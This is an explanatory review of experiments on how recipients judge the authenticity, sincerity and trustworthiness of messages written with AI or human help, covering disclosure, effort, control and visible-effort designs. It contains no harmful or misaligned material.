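Another group learned that Roberta had asked the florist, a stranger, to write the note. Its authenticity rating fell to 2.15, almost exactly as far as with ChatGPT. Dorigoni and Giardino describe the AI decline as the steepest, but the two declines did not differ significantly. With only 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a modestly larger drop for AI. Still, people who read that AI wrote a message also learn that the sender did not, and participants may have been reacting mostly to that.

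### When the AI is the speaker

Some of the largest experiments with identical texts concern empathy. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) describes nine studies by Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues, with more than 6,000 participants. Participants rated the same kind of AI-generated reply as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a person had written it.

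In one of the studies, which Zhao (2025) explains in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, participants described a recent emotional experience and then waited 60 seconds, believing that either an AI or another participant was writing a reply. In fact, an AI wrote every reply to fit what the participant had said. The replies therefore differed from person to person, but the AI produced them in the same way whether participants were told to expect a reply from an AI or a human. This is more lifelike than a vignette because people were reading replies about their own experiences.

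In the original study, the human label raised ratings of empathy by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). Zhao repeated it as a class project with a different AI model and 272 participants, and found a somewhat larger gap (d = 0.47). In the replication, the gap was clear in ratings of how much the responder shared participants' feelings or cared about them, but smaller and not significant in ratings of how well the responder understood them. This may be because people find it easier to believe that a machine can understand sadness than that it can feel it.

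These results don't transfer directly to messages from friends. Participants who believed that an AI had replied to them also believed that no human had felt anything about their experience. John's labelled apology still came from John, who might be sorry and might make amends. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) treats this difference as central, and proposes that human empathy matters because it changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment. A friend's AI-assisted sympathy might still predict future help, such as a lift to the hospital, which a chatbot's sympathy does not.

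The penalty for the AI label was much smaller in the empathy study, which involved no human sender, than for John's apology. The comparison is loose, because one study measured the empathy in a reply and the other measured the warmth of a sender. But the difference could be real, because a chatbot that writes a sympathetic reply has done what it was supposed to do, whereas a friend who has a chatbot write an apology may have failed to do something they owed the recipient.

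In Rubin and colleagues' research, participants also found supposedly human replies less empathic the more they believed that AI had edited them, according to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026). In publicity for the research, Perry warned that "the more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow" (British Friends of the Hebrew University, *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*).

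Of the nine studies' findings, this one is the closest to Daniel and Ruth's case, but it is weaker evidence than the label effect because a reply that seemed cold may have made people suspect AI. Zhao found a link in the same direction among participants who thought a human had replied, but it wasn't significant.

The wording of a reply can also outweigh its label. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, finds that people rate AI-written text as more empathic than human-written text, but rate any text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it. Wenger and colleagues repeatedly let participants choose between a human and an AI, then showed them a real reply from the source they chose. People preferred to choose humans, yet rated the AI's replies as better and even as showing more effort. Because the replies themselves differed, this was not a test of labels, but it does suggest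 that readers infer effort partly from the text, even when they know an AI wrote it.

### Studies that found little or no penalty

*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (Diamond, 2024) found that labels had no significant effect on how people rated everyday texts. The 26 volunteers, mostly university students in science and technology subjects, read 18 messages such as gossip, invitations and requests for recommendations. Each person saw six messages labeled as written with AI help, six labeled as written without it, and six with no label. They rated every message from 0 to 10 for tone, clarity and how well the writer conveyed their intent.

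The title makes a stronger claim than a study of 26 people can support. Messages with the AI label averaged 0.33 points lower for clarity than those labelled as written without AI, and the data were compatible with a gap of up to about 0.8 points. Diamond accepts that there may be an effect that a larger sample could detect. The study also didn't measure warmth, sincerity or authenticity. Someone can think that a text has a friendly tone and a clear purpose but still doubt that the sender meant it. A request for a film recommendation also contains little feeling to doubt.

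*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which participants rated advice to a friend facing a possible break-up. People had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the other half. The researchers varied the label independently of the real author, so they could measure the effects of both the words and the label in the same experiment.

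In the first experiment, the label had no significant effect on ratings of quality or of three kinds of empathy. Participants who saw no label gave nearly the same ratings as those who thought that people had written the advice, whereas readers of Roberta's note rated it higher once they learned that she had written it. But the researchers excluded the 31 per cent of participants who could not correctly recall what they had been told about the author in the instructions. This left 641 people, with 218 in the group with the human label, 268 in the group with the AI label and 155 in the group with no label. Such uneven losses weaken the protection of random assignment, because the groups may no longer have been comparable.

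In the second experiment, Festor and colleagues made the label hard to miss by repeating it on every page and adding a picture of a person or a robot. This time, among the 500 participants in the final sample, the AI label lowered ratings of quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5, and ratings of how much the author seemed to share the friend's feelings from 3.41 to 3.08.

The researchers counted the other two empathy ratings as unaffected because they called a difference significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 1 per cent of the time. Both differences would have passed the 5 per cent threshold that most psychologists use, so the results are better evidence of a small penalty than of none. The actual author mattered more than the label, as participants rated GPT-4's advice about half a standard deviation higher in quality than human advice, whichever label the advice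 carried.

The kind of message probably explains part of the difference from John's apology. Participants judged advice from a stranger to someone else's friend, so their own relationships weren't involved. Good advice about a break-up is also useful even if its author feels nothing, while an apology has little use if the sender isn't sorry.

Political arguments depend even less on the writer's feelings. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that a human policy expert had written it, some that an AI had, and some were told nothing about its author. The messages shifted views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that shift or to how accurate people thought the message was.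 Of those who saw a label, 92 per cent believed it, so inattention can't explain the result. Readers could judge the case for paying athletes without knowing whether its author cared about athletes, but a recipient can't judge an apology that way.

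## Experiments that vary how much of the message the system writes

Most label experiments compare a message the sender wrote with one that AI wrote or helped to write. But Daniel could let software fix one clumsy sentence in his note to Ruth, rewrite half of it or write the whole thing. Ruth's opinion might fall a little with each sentence that isn't his. Or it might drop as soon as she learns that AI had any part in the note, and hardly depend on how much AI wrote. In that case, if Daniel tells her he used AI, he gains little by limiting it to light edits.

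### Apologies between colleagues

Some early evidence suggests that a little AI help might be harmless. *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) reports three vignette experiments about a conflict at work in which one person used AI tools to apologise. At the time, machine translation was a more familiar form of AI help than chatbots, especially in offices where people speak different languages.

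In all three experiments, participants found the apology less authentic and were less willing to forgive when the person apologizing had chosen to use AI tools. Admitting the AI use made no difference, which counts against the theory that recipients object only to being deceived.

The one exception was that perceived authenticity didn't suffer when the person used only one of three available tools. Glikson and Asscher attribute this to control, because with limited help the final wording stays close to what the person originally meant to say. By that reasoning, only translating an apology or correcting its grammar shouldn't make it seem much less authentic.

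But a person who uses one of three tools has also chosen not to use the other two. Participants may have given the person credit for restraint, or assumed that the person did more of the work.

### From no AI to nothing but AI

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins compared three levels of AI involvement in a preregistered 2026 experiment, reported in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*. They showed 547 participants a message in favour of remote work from someone called JT. Half read it as a work email and half as a social media post. Participants then learned one of three things: that JT wrote it without AI, that JT wrote part of it and used a tool such as ChatGPT to refine and present their thoughts, or that the tool wrote all of it without JT's help or oversight.

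Participants then rated JT's trustworthiness and answered questions about authenticity, such as whether the text suggested that JT stands by their beliefs. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | JT alone | JT with AI help | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity, work email | 5.59 | 5.39 | 4.12 |
| Authenticity, social media post | 5.75 | 5.20 | 4.36 |
| Trustworthiness, work email | 5.53 | 5.38 | 4.11 |
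| Trustworthiness, social media post | 5.59 | 4.80 | 4.15 |

Across the two media, authenticity averaged 5.67 when JT wrote alone, 5.30 with AI help and 4.24 when AI wrote everything. Trustworthiness fell from 5.56 to 5.09 to 4.13. Each drop was statistically significant, so even partial help lowered ratings. That help accounted for about a quarter of the total fall in authenticity and a third of the fall in trustworthiness, and the rest came when AI wrote everything.

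The last step may be so large because the AI-only description was extreme. If JT had no oversight of the text, participants could reasonably wonder whether JT had read it. Most people who have a chatbot write an email at least type a prompt and look at the draft, but the experiment didn't test that case.

On the authenticity scale, a 4 meant that the participant was unsure whether the description fitted JT. An average of 4.24 is close to that, so participants as a group did not decide that JT was a fake. They may have felt that they learned little about JT from a text JT had no part in, which would fit the theory that AI makes a message weaker evidence about its sender. They also disagreed more, with the standard deviation of the authenticity ratings for the work email rising from 0.88 when JT wrote alone to 1.53 when AI did. The average therefore probably combines people who still believed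 JT with people who didn't. One participant who read the AI-only email still thought that JT believed in working from home.

A second set of questions asked whether JT seemed strongly influenced by other people's opinions and outside pressure. AI help made no detectable difference, and only the AI-only text did worse. The results followed the same pattern when participants said how likely they were to use the information to form their own opinion.

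AI help lowered JT's trustworthiness more on social media (0.79 points) than in the work email (0.15 points). The drop for the email was not significant, although the data are consistent with a drop of about half a point. Sahebi and colleagues suggest that people expect personal expression on social media and treat AI as an ordinary productivity tool at work. But they also wrote the post more casually than the email, so the wording could have contributed to the difference.

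Among participants who read that JT had AI help, 18 per cent failed a question about who wrote the text, and nearly all of them answered that a human had. The researchers excluded these people from the main analysis, but the findings held with them included.

### The disclosure paradox

Sahebi and colleagues also asked participants about AI disclosure in general. On average, participants rated its importance at 5.40 out of 7. They then rated how they would view a text if its writer disclosed using AI to help write it, from 1 ("much more negatively") to 7 ("much more positively"). The average was 4.17, although the researchers had predicted it would be below 4, the neutral point.

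People want disclosure and don't expect to hold it against the writer, but the ratings of JT show that they do. Sahebi and colleagues call this the disclosure paradox. They worry that it rewards people for hiding their AI use, and that people will want others to disclose without doing so themselves. They also think the penalty could be unfair to people who need AI most, such as those writing in a second language.

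Wanting disclosure is consistent with rating a message lower after learning that AI was involved, since some participants said they wanted to know about AI so that they could judge a text properly. It is odd, though, that people seem unable to predict how they will react.

Even that mismatch is smaller than it first appears. The question was about AI that helps someone write, so the fair comparison is with JT's AI-assisted message, which was rated 0.38 points lower for authenticity, rather than the AI-only message, which was rated 1.43 lower. The experiment also had no version in which JT said nothing about AI. The comparison group learned that JT had used none, and such reassurance can raise ratings, as it did for Roberta's note to her friend in hospital. Compared with saying nothing, disclosing AI help might therefore lower JT's ratings by less than these figures suggest. Sahebi and colleagues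 acknowledge that they inferred the paradox by comparing general attitudes with ratings of particular messages, and did not test it directly.

Fang and colleagues provide some evidence for the worry about double standards. When the writer let the AI take the lead, participants who imagined being the writer had about 80 per cent lower odds of calling disclosure necessary than those who imagined being the reader. The gap almost disappeared when the writer deliberately steered the AI, because readers became more relaxed about disclosure and writers, if anything, became slightly stricter.

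### Eleven levels of AI

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) used eleven levels of AI involvement, which can show the shape of the decline in more detail than three. Its 261 Japanese participants each read four texts from a set of 18, which included a thank-you letter, an apology, a diary entry, an encyclopedia article and a passage from a novel. They rated each text's author for qualities such as trustworthiness and caring. Then they learned what percentage of the text AI had generated or edited, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again.

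GPT-4o had actually written every text, and the researchers chose at random which sentences to highlight, so the percentage a participant saw did not depend on the wording.

The higher the percentage of the message written by AI, the lower participants rated the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and the less interested they were in future contact with the author. Participants who said they knew more about AI tended to be more forgiving.

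This is good evidence that the penalty grows with the system's share of the message. It is weaker evidence about whether some of the penalty appears as soon as the system writes any of the message, because Nakano and colleagues fitted a straight line through all eleven levels. If ratings dropped sharply between 0 and 10 per cent and slowly after that, a straight line would not show the change.

The results for interpersonal texts may reflect an early drop. For the thank-you letter, an email to an old friend and a letter to a friend in hospital, ratings of how much the author cared fell by about half a point more per question, on a seven-point scale, than they did for factual texts such as the encyclopedia article. This extra drop was roughly constant, with no significant increase as the percentage written by AI rose. A straight-line fit would show the same pattern if ratings dropped suddenly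 at the first sign of AI. Another possible explanation is that warm letters earned their authors higher ratings for caring to begin with, which left more room for a fall.

Participants' comments show that the kind of message matters even when the percentage is the same. One who learned that AI had produced 10 per cent of an apology letter doubted its sincerity because the writer had used AI "even just a little". Another saw the same percentage on instructions for operating industrial equipment and didn't change their ratings, because they assumed AI had filled in a few gaps.

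Of 103 comments complaining that the author had been lazy or had handed over too much of the work, 77 (75 per cent) concerned texts with an AI share of at least 50 per cent, although those texts made up about 55 per cent of the conditions.

A percentage is a crude measure of control, as Nakano and colleagues recognise. Suppose AI wrote one of the ten sentences in Daniel's apology to Ruth. She may not care if it was "I hope the weather is better where you are", but she may if it was "I'm sorry I let your tomatoes die", the only sentence she was waiting for.

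### Congratulations from the boss

In a 2025 study, Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman surveyed 1,158 full-time professionals in the United States about an email congratulating a team on reaching its goals (Dolan, 2025, *Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere*). Some participants imagined that their supervisor had sent the email, and others that they had sent it themselves. The AI's contribution ranged from light editing to writing most of the email from a short prompt, which some participants could see. The researchers highlighted the passages that AI had written or edited, according to USC Marshall's *AI-Assisted Emails May Put Trustworthiness at Risk in Workplace Communications*.

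The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83 per cent of participants thought a supervisor was sincere when the supervisor's email was written with light AI help, but only 40 to 52 per cent did when the help was heavy. The share who found the email professional fell less, from 95 per cent to around 70. Participants thought less of the sender of a heavily assisted email, but they did not think the email was less effective, and sometimes thought it was slightly more so.

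Cardon told USC Marshall that there is "almost no penalty" when a manager uses AI for a little editing. This is plausible, since 83 per cent is high. But participants saw only emails written with low, medium or high assistance, and an email written without AI might have done better still.

Participants judged authorship and sincerity separately. In the heavy-help version that hid the prompt, only 25 per cent agreed that the supervisor was the author, compared with 93 per cent for light help. At least 40 per cent still thought the supervisor was sincere, so at least 15 per cent must have thought the supervisor meant the congratulations without regarding them as the author, as someone might with a signed greeting card. These answers are hard to explain with a theory based purely on control.

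Many of the others called the supervisor lazy, or felt that a boss who cared about the team would have found time to write a few sentences. Some questioned the competence of a manager who needed help with such a simple email. Participants who imagined sending the email themselves gave similar ratings at every level of help. Cardon thinks employees imagine that a manager who uses AI hasn't taken the time to think the message through, but assume they would check their own AI-written emails carefully.

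Most participants were nevertheless comfortable with a supervisor using AI for this email, even heavily. People can accept AI use at work and still treat an email written with it as weaker evidence of what their boss is like.

*Perceptions of Professionalism and Authenticity in AI-Assisted Writing*, by Coman and Cardon, describes an earlier survey of 887 working adults by the same two researchers. The survey varied whether participants knew about the AI, not how much of the message the AI had written. Participants viewed the AI-generated messages favourably either way, but Sahebi and colleagues note in their review of the research that disclosure lowered ratings for sincerity and caring.

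### When the sender finishes the job

Light use of AI seems risky for some kinds of message. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six preregistered studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, with 3,935 British participants. Participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code and schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows.

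For personal messages, participants thought AI users were less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. This held when the person finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and was honest about it. Collins says in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds* that it also held when the writing was high quality.

These results seem to conflict with Glikson and Asscher's finding about limited use and Cardon's remark about light editing. One likely reason is that the occasions differ. A bride may expect every word of her husband's vows to be his own, but few employees expect that of an email about quarterly targets.

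Whether the person or the AI writes first may also matter. A manager who has AI tidy up an email has already decided what to say. Someone who finishes a love letter that ChatGPT began may have spent an evening on it, but the AI determined how it starts and perhaps what it is about. Both could truthfully say they wrote "with some help from AI", so a label that reports only the amount of help would not distinguish the two cases. This is one reason Nakano and colleagues want disclosures to explain what the AI did.

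Claessens and his colleagues think effort matters mainly because of what people infer from it. In their view, when a sender saves effort on a personal message, people think the words are less authentically the sender's own and that the sender cares less about the task. People don't draw these conclusions when someone saves effort on a schedule. This explains why the penalty depends so much on the task, but not how much of it would remain if the sender had worked hard and the AI had still chosen the words.

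### Separating effort from control

Almost all of these experiments share a limitation. When the AI writes more, the sender usually works less and decides less, so participants who learn how much the AI wrote can infer both changes. *Negative Perceptions of Outsourcing to Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the British research, has the same problem in its comparison between using AI as a tool and delegating the task entirely.

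The table sorts the experimental conditions by how much effort participants would probably assume the sender made and how much control the system had over content and wording.

| | Low system control | High system control |
|---|---|---|
| **High sender effort** | Sahebi and colleagues: JT alone or with AI help. Nakano and colleagues: small AI share. Glikson and Asscher: one tool. Cardon and Coman: light editing. Claessens and colleagues: no AI, or AI as a tool. | Empty for authenticity. Fang and colleagues covered it for disclosure. |
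| **Low sender effort** | Empty for authenticity. Fang and colleagues covered it for disclosure. | Sahebi and colleagues: AI alone. Nakano and colleagues: large AI share. Glikson and Asscher: fuller use of the tools. Cardon and Coman: heavy help. Claessens and colleagues: full delegation. |

Some placements are debatable, especially for people who used AI as a tool, since they may have saved a lot of effort. But moving them would still leave the empty cells without a clear test.

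A little arithmetic shows why the empty cells matter. JT's authenticity fell by 1.43 points between the message JT wrote alone and the one AI wrote alone. Suppose that effort and control were the only causes and that their effects simply add up. Then:

drop from less effort + drop from less control = 1.43

The experiment would have produced the same averages whether effort accounted for 1.3 points and control for 0.13, or the reverse. Testing eleven levels shows the combined effect in more detail than testing fewer would, but it can't separate effort from control if the two change together at every level.

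Fang and colleagues varied the writer's control over the text separately from the writer's effort. How much readers wanted AI use disclosed depended on control but not detectably on effort. This doesn't establish how authentic readers would find the text. The study used only eight of the 16 possible combinations of its four factors, which reduced the number of participants needed but means the design can't cleanly show whether effort matters more when the writer is in control.

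*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports another experiment, this one with real editing. Readers rated AI-written paragraphs and, where the writers had changed them, the edited versions too. The main study had about 10,000 paragraphs, with an average of ten readers for each, and the ratings covered 29 qualities of the text and its writer. Nobody told the readers about the AI or the editing, so the experiment can test how editing changes the impression a text makes, but not whether people give the sender credit for editing it.

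A direct test would use one thank-you note and four descriptions of how Daniel produced it. He would spend either an hour or two minutes on it, and either he or the AI would decide what it said and how. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants rated its authenticity like this:

| | Daniel chose the content and words | The AI chose them |
|---|---|---|
| **One hour** | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| **Two minutes** | 5.4 | 4.2 |

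Daniel would lose 1.2 points by giving up control, whether he spent an hour or two minutes, and 0.4 by saving time, whoever chose the words. An experiment that compared only the top left cell with the bottom right would show a drop of 1.6, but not that three quarters of it came from control. If the ratings in the top right and bottom left were swapped, effort would be the larger cause, and the overall drop would still be 1.6.

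## Effort without AI: help from other people and messages made by hand

People asked others for help with difficult letters long before chatbots existed. If recipients dislike AI-assisted messages mainly because the sender saved effort, they should also mind when another person supplied the words, and they should like a message better when they can see the effort that went into it.

Testing the first prediction can show whether machines are the problem, but it can't separate the effects of effort and control, because a sender who lets someone else write the message usually gives up both.

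### Friends who get help

In *Artificial intelligence and perceived effort in relationship maintenance* (2023), Bingjie Liu, Jin Kang and Lewen Wei compared a friend who wrote a message alone with friends who had help from an AI or from another person. The experiment dates from ChatGPT's first year, when few people had received a message written with a chatbot's help.

The three researchers started from two theories about close relationships. According to equity theory, people compare what they put into a relationship with what the other person puts in. The investment model links commitment to satisfaction and to what people have already invested. Both theories suggest that people will feel less satisfied with a friendship, and less certain about it, if their friend seems to make less effort.

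Ohio State University's *AI can help write a message to a friend* (2023) reports that participants thought a fictional friend who used AI had made less effort than one who wrote the message alone, and that the effect went beyond the message itself. But AI help did not differ significantly from another person's help in perceived effort, satisfaction, uncertainty or appropriateness, according to *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023), also from Ohio State.

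The effort explanation predicts this result, which is some evidence against the idea that people simply dislike machines. The result doesn't prove that the two kinds of help are equally harmful, since an experiment can fail to detect a small additional harm from AI help. Participants also imagined the friendship, so their reported satisfaction was a guess about how they would feel.

In *What if I Use Help for This?*, the same researchers, Wei, Kang and Liu, ran a survey experiment on a much wider range of favours. Each of the 114 American participants rated three of 25 activities that friends do for each other, such as writing a birthday card or recommending a film. They said how much it would bother them, and how inappropriate it would be, if a close friend got help from an online community such as Reddit instead of doing the activity alone. They answered the same questions about help from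 an AI system. The combined scale ran from 1 (no objection) to 7 (a strong objection).

| What the friend does | Objection to help from an online community | Objection to help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a romantic partner | 5.82 | 5.55 |
| Writes a birthday card | 5.09 | 5.14 |
| Writes about their feelings for the friendship | 4.78 | 4.84 |
| Writes supportive messages in a hard time | 4.53 | 5.34 |
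| Writes a letter of gratitude | 3.37 | 3.90 |
| Gives advice on financial goals | 3.39 | 3.00 |
| Recommends a news story | 2.62 | 2.85 |

Across all 25 activities, objections averaged 3.78 for online help and 4.02 for AI. Participants who objected to one usually objected to the other (the correlation was 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Wei and colleagues didn't test whether the difference could be due to chance. A rough calculation from their published figures suggests that it probably isn't due to chance, but the difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

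The activity mattered more than whether a person or AI helped with it. Participants rated how important it was that a friend did each activity out of sincere effort, and how far the activity depended on personal judgment and emotion instead of facts and logic. For each extra point on sincerity, participants objected to help 0.25 points more strongly, whether it came from people or AI. For each extra point on personal judgment, they objected 0.32 points more strongly to human help and 0.31 points more strongly to AI help. Together, the two ratings accounted for only about 11 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

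A few results don't quite fit the pattern. Recommending jobs that suit someone's skills tied for the highest sincerity rating, 6 out of 7, yet participants hardly minded if a friend got help doing this for them. That makes sense if the goal is to find you a job. A friend who asks around about jobs may be making more effort, while one who asks strangers what to write in your birthday card seems to be making less.

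The gap between AI help and human help was widest for supportive messages, at 0.81 points. This could mean that people object to AI in particular when they need comfort. But only 10 to 16 people rated each activity, and with 25 comparisons, a few gaps are likely to look large by chance. The same uncertainty applies to the surprisingly relaxed view of help with gratitude letters, which would otherwise be good news for Daniel.

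The correlation may also be strong because people tend to give similar answers to two nearly identical questions about the same activity. Respondents didn't read any messages, so the survey measured their rules for their friends, which may be stricter or looser than their reactions when they receive a birthday card.

### The florist and the friend

The best comparison of reactions to an actual message is Dorigoni and Giardino's experiment on the note that Roberta sent with flowers to her friend Anna. The table gives participants' average ratings out of 5, before and after they learned who had written the note.

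| Rating of the note | Roberta wrote it | ChatGPT wrote it | The florist wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.83 → 4.35 | 3.78 → 2.08 | 3.80 → 2.15 |
| Respect | 4.42 → 4.22 | 4.42 → 3.40 | 4.35 → 3.60 |
| Creativity | 2.50 → 2.98 | 2.55 → 2.30 | 2.68 → 2.65 |

Authenticity fell by nearly the same amount for ChatGPT and the florist. The results are compatible with Roberta losing up to about 0.7 points more with ChatGPT than with the florist, or up to about 0.6 points less. Respect fell further for ChatGPT, but the difference was not significant.

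Learning that the florist had written the note barely changed participants' ratings of its creativity. The ratings fell slightly when they learned that ChatGPT had written it, but that drop could be due to chance. People seem to have kept their opinion of the prose while changing their minds about what it showed about Roberta.

Dorigoni and Giardino explain the results by emotional closeness. They think words feel genuine when they come from someone close to the recipient, but not when they come from a stranger or a machine. Their data support part of this, since the florist's words felt less genuine even though a person wrote them.

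But Roberta was Anna's friend in every version. She thought of Anna, bought the flowers and put her name on the note, yet none of that protected her when someone else supplied the text. The versions differed in whether Roberta had written the note she signed. To test closeness separately, researchers would need a third kind of helper, say a husband of Roberta's who has known Anna for twenty years. His words should be received better than the florist's if the writer's closeness to Anna is what counts, and about as badly if people want the sender's own words.

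A follow-up with 40 more people added a fourth source, a note found on Google. When Anna was terminally ill, participants found the florist's note more authentic than the AI's, which hints that it matters whether a machine wrote the note. It would be unwise to rely on this result, because Dorigoni and Giardino describe the follow-up as exploratory, and two of its four authenticity averages, along with their standard deviations, are identical to ones from the main experiment, although the participants were supposed to be different people.

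None of this shows how recipients respond when the helper works hard. In Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano writes heartfelt love letters to Roxane in Christian's name and crosses enemy lines to post them. Christian should get some credit for Cyrano's trouble if recipients value the total labour behind a message, as a simple version of the effort heuristic implies, but none if they want the sender's own effort or words. The florist experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because participants never learned whether the florist spent an hour on the note or copied a stock message.

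The evidence on human help narrows the advice that senders can draw from research on AI. Collins quotes the psychologist Jim Everett's warning that "AI is no substitute for investing effort into our interpersonal relationships", but these results suggest that help from a florist isn't much of a substitute either.

### Effort that recipients can see

The second prediction is that a message feels more personal when the recipient can see the work that went into it. Research on this began well before ChatGPT, among designers who worried that "likes" and autocomplete had made keeping in touch too easy.

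The design researcher Panos Markopoulos distinguished procedural effort, the work of operating a system (such as finding stamps), from personal effort, which goes into making something right for the recipient (such as remembering that she hates lilies). Recipients generally care about personal effort, though procedural effort can matter when it shows what the sender was willing to go through. On this view, spending forty minutes telling an AI to "make it warmer" would be mostly procedural effort, even though it takes as long as writing a good letter.

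In 2017 Ryan Kelly and his colleagues interviewed people about messages that had taken meaningful effort. *Auggie* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) summarises that work, listing five things people valued: that the sender went out of their way, crafted something, overcame a personal difficulty, gave time, and took account of the recipient and what they believe. Since only one of the five is about time, a shy man's three-line apology might still show several of the others.

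Interviews like these are a good way to learn what people treasure and the reasons they give, but they can't show that the effort caused the affection. People may remember effort better when they already love the person who made it. Someone who loves their grandmother will probably remember the trouble she took over a letter, and may forget a letter from a company that took just as much work.

### Replaying a message

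People who receive a digital message usually can't see the work that went into it. Daniel may delete three openings before he settles on a fourth, and Ruth sees only the fourth. In *Designing for Reflection on Sender Effort in Close Personal Communication*, Kelly, Gooch and Watts (2018) asked what would happen if recipients could see more of that work. They built three mock-ups and interviewed 12 people, aged 19 to 32, as they tried them.

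One mock-up replayed the sender's screen, so participants watched a man called Sam type three paragraphs, fix typos, delete sentences and move passages around. Another put meters beside a message, with counts of words changed and deleted. In the third, participants dug up a buried message by pressing a key repeatedly. They had to press it more times when the sender had supposedly worked harder, up to 300 times for the longest message.

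Participants liked the general idea. One said the replay "makes me feel closer to the sender". Another didn't mind whether a message had ten words or fifty, but thought that revising it showed care. Participants were less impressed by plain counts, because someone can write many words without thinking. They also couldn't tell what the digging represented.

The participants also raised three objections. Half of them expected the replay to become boring, and some would save it for special occasions such as a friend's wedding announcement. Several wanted to see other people's drafts but not show their own. They also saw straight away that senders could fake the evidence. "You could actually cheat the system if you do more than usual", one participant said of the meters.

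This last objection matters most for the theory. Participants wanted to know whether the sender had worked willingly or just to look diligent, and a count of deleted words cannot show that. A sender who knows that the recipient will watch a replay may write in a way that looks diligent.

The study records first reactions to invented messages from strangers. Participants said that seeing someone's effort would make them feel closer to that person, but the study didn't measure whether it did. They also wanted to see other people's drafts while hiding their own, which suggests that a feature showing effort might be less popular in everyday use than it was in interviews.

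The same team tested Message Builder with users, an app that encouraged pairs of people to send each other longer and longer messages. Zhang and colleagues report that some of the conversations were meaningful, but that users found all the reading and writing inconvenient. Kelly's team concluded that people can resent effort as easily as value it, depending on how it comes about. *It's More Like a Letter*, by Kelly, Gooch and Watts, starts from the worry that quick, convenient tools may crowd out messages written with thought and care. An app that demands length can lead people to type more without putting more thought into their messages.

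### A handmade bear

Auggie, an iPhone app, was an attempt to keep the personal effort of making a message and remove the tedious part. Its users made short scenes with an animated bear that appeared to stand in the recipient's room when viewed through the phone's camera. They moved the bear's arms and spine by hand, put a photograph on its T-shirt, drew in the air around it and added music or a voice note. To send the scene, they blew into the microphone, which launched a paper plane carrying the bear. The app recorded much of this work, and recipients could watch it afterwards.

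Zhang and colleagues had first asked people online about the last time they or someone else had made an extra effort over the internet. In the 49 usable answers, the most memorable efforts suited the recipient's interests, as when a friend sang someone's favourite song over a call to cheer them up. Most of these happened on ordinary days rather than on occasions like birthdays.

Fifteen pairs of friends, partners and siblings who lived apart then used the app for two weeks. In interviews, many compared the bears to gifts or handmade cards, and some said they felt closer to their partner. The recordings could also count against a sender, because they could show a lack of effort. One participant said "you could kind of see if they put effort" into a bear, or hadn't.

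Making a message by hand evidently isn't enough to make it fit the occasion. Some participants found the bear wrong for serious subjects. One woman, whose friend's father was in the hospital, didn't want to send sympathy through the app because it felt like "coming from an AR bear versus me personally", even though she would have made every one of the bear's gestures herself.

The study is better evidence that people enjoyed the app than that effort improved their relationships. The researchers, several of whom worked for Snap, the company behind Snapchat, asked participants to send a bear every day and paid them up to $50. Participants sent an average of 11.2 in two weeks, slightly fewer than requested, with totals ranging from 3 to 25. There was no comparison group that exchanged ordinary messages or ready-made bears, and pairs who agree to contact each other daily might feel closer with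 any app. Ten of the 25 pairs recruited also dropped out or failed to meet the requirements, so the results describe only the remaining 15.

A stronger test would give everyone the same finished bear, but show half the recipients a recording of a friend building it and the other half a recording of the friend choosing it from a menu. Researchers could do the same with a thank-you note, showing some recipients a replay of the sender typing it and others a replay of the sender pasting it from ChatGPT. If recipients who saw the typing rated the note higher, that would show that they valued visible authorship itself, not only the idea of it. The two replays would still differ in both effort and control, so researchers would need a third, showing the sender working on prompts for an hour, to separate them.

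### Handwriting, mistakes and polish

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people saw handwritten letters as more effortful than long emails, even when both took the same time and thought. If so, part of a letter's advantage is that the effort is visible. Readers can see the pen strokes, crossed-out words and uneven lines in a letter, but they can't see what was deleted from an email.

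It is less clear whether this makes the recipient believe the words more. Dorigoni and Giardino state in their discussion that handwritten notes did better than typed ones in every condition, but they report no ratings for handwritten notes, and the note in their scenario was printed, so that claim shouldn't count as a result. Handwriting also doesn't prove that the sender thought of the words. If Daniel copies out a note by ChatGPT, Ruth can see only that he spent ten minutes on her.

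Small mistakes are another possible sign that a person made something. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 70 people, mostly students, about visible effort in creative works such as art and music. Asked what made effort most visible, participants chose videos of the work in progress most often (23.1 per cent), followed by the time spent (15.6 per cent) and written explanations (15.0 per cent). Mistakes and changes ranked lower. On average, participants rated the importance of imperfection to their idea of human-made art at 3.16 out of 5, close to "moderately important".

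In the same survey, 72.9 per cent said they would pay more for a piece by a person with visible effort than for a piece by AI with no visible process. This is the "struggle premium" in the paper's title. But the two pieces differ in both who made them and whether the work shows, so we can't tell which difference people would pay for. A fairer test of the value of struggle would compare two human pieces, one with a visible process and one without. The survey also didn't involve real payments, and people often say they would pay more than they actually do.

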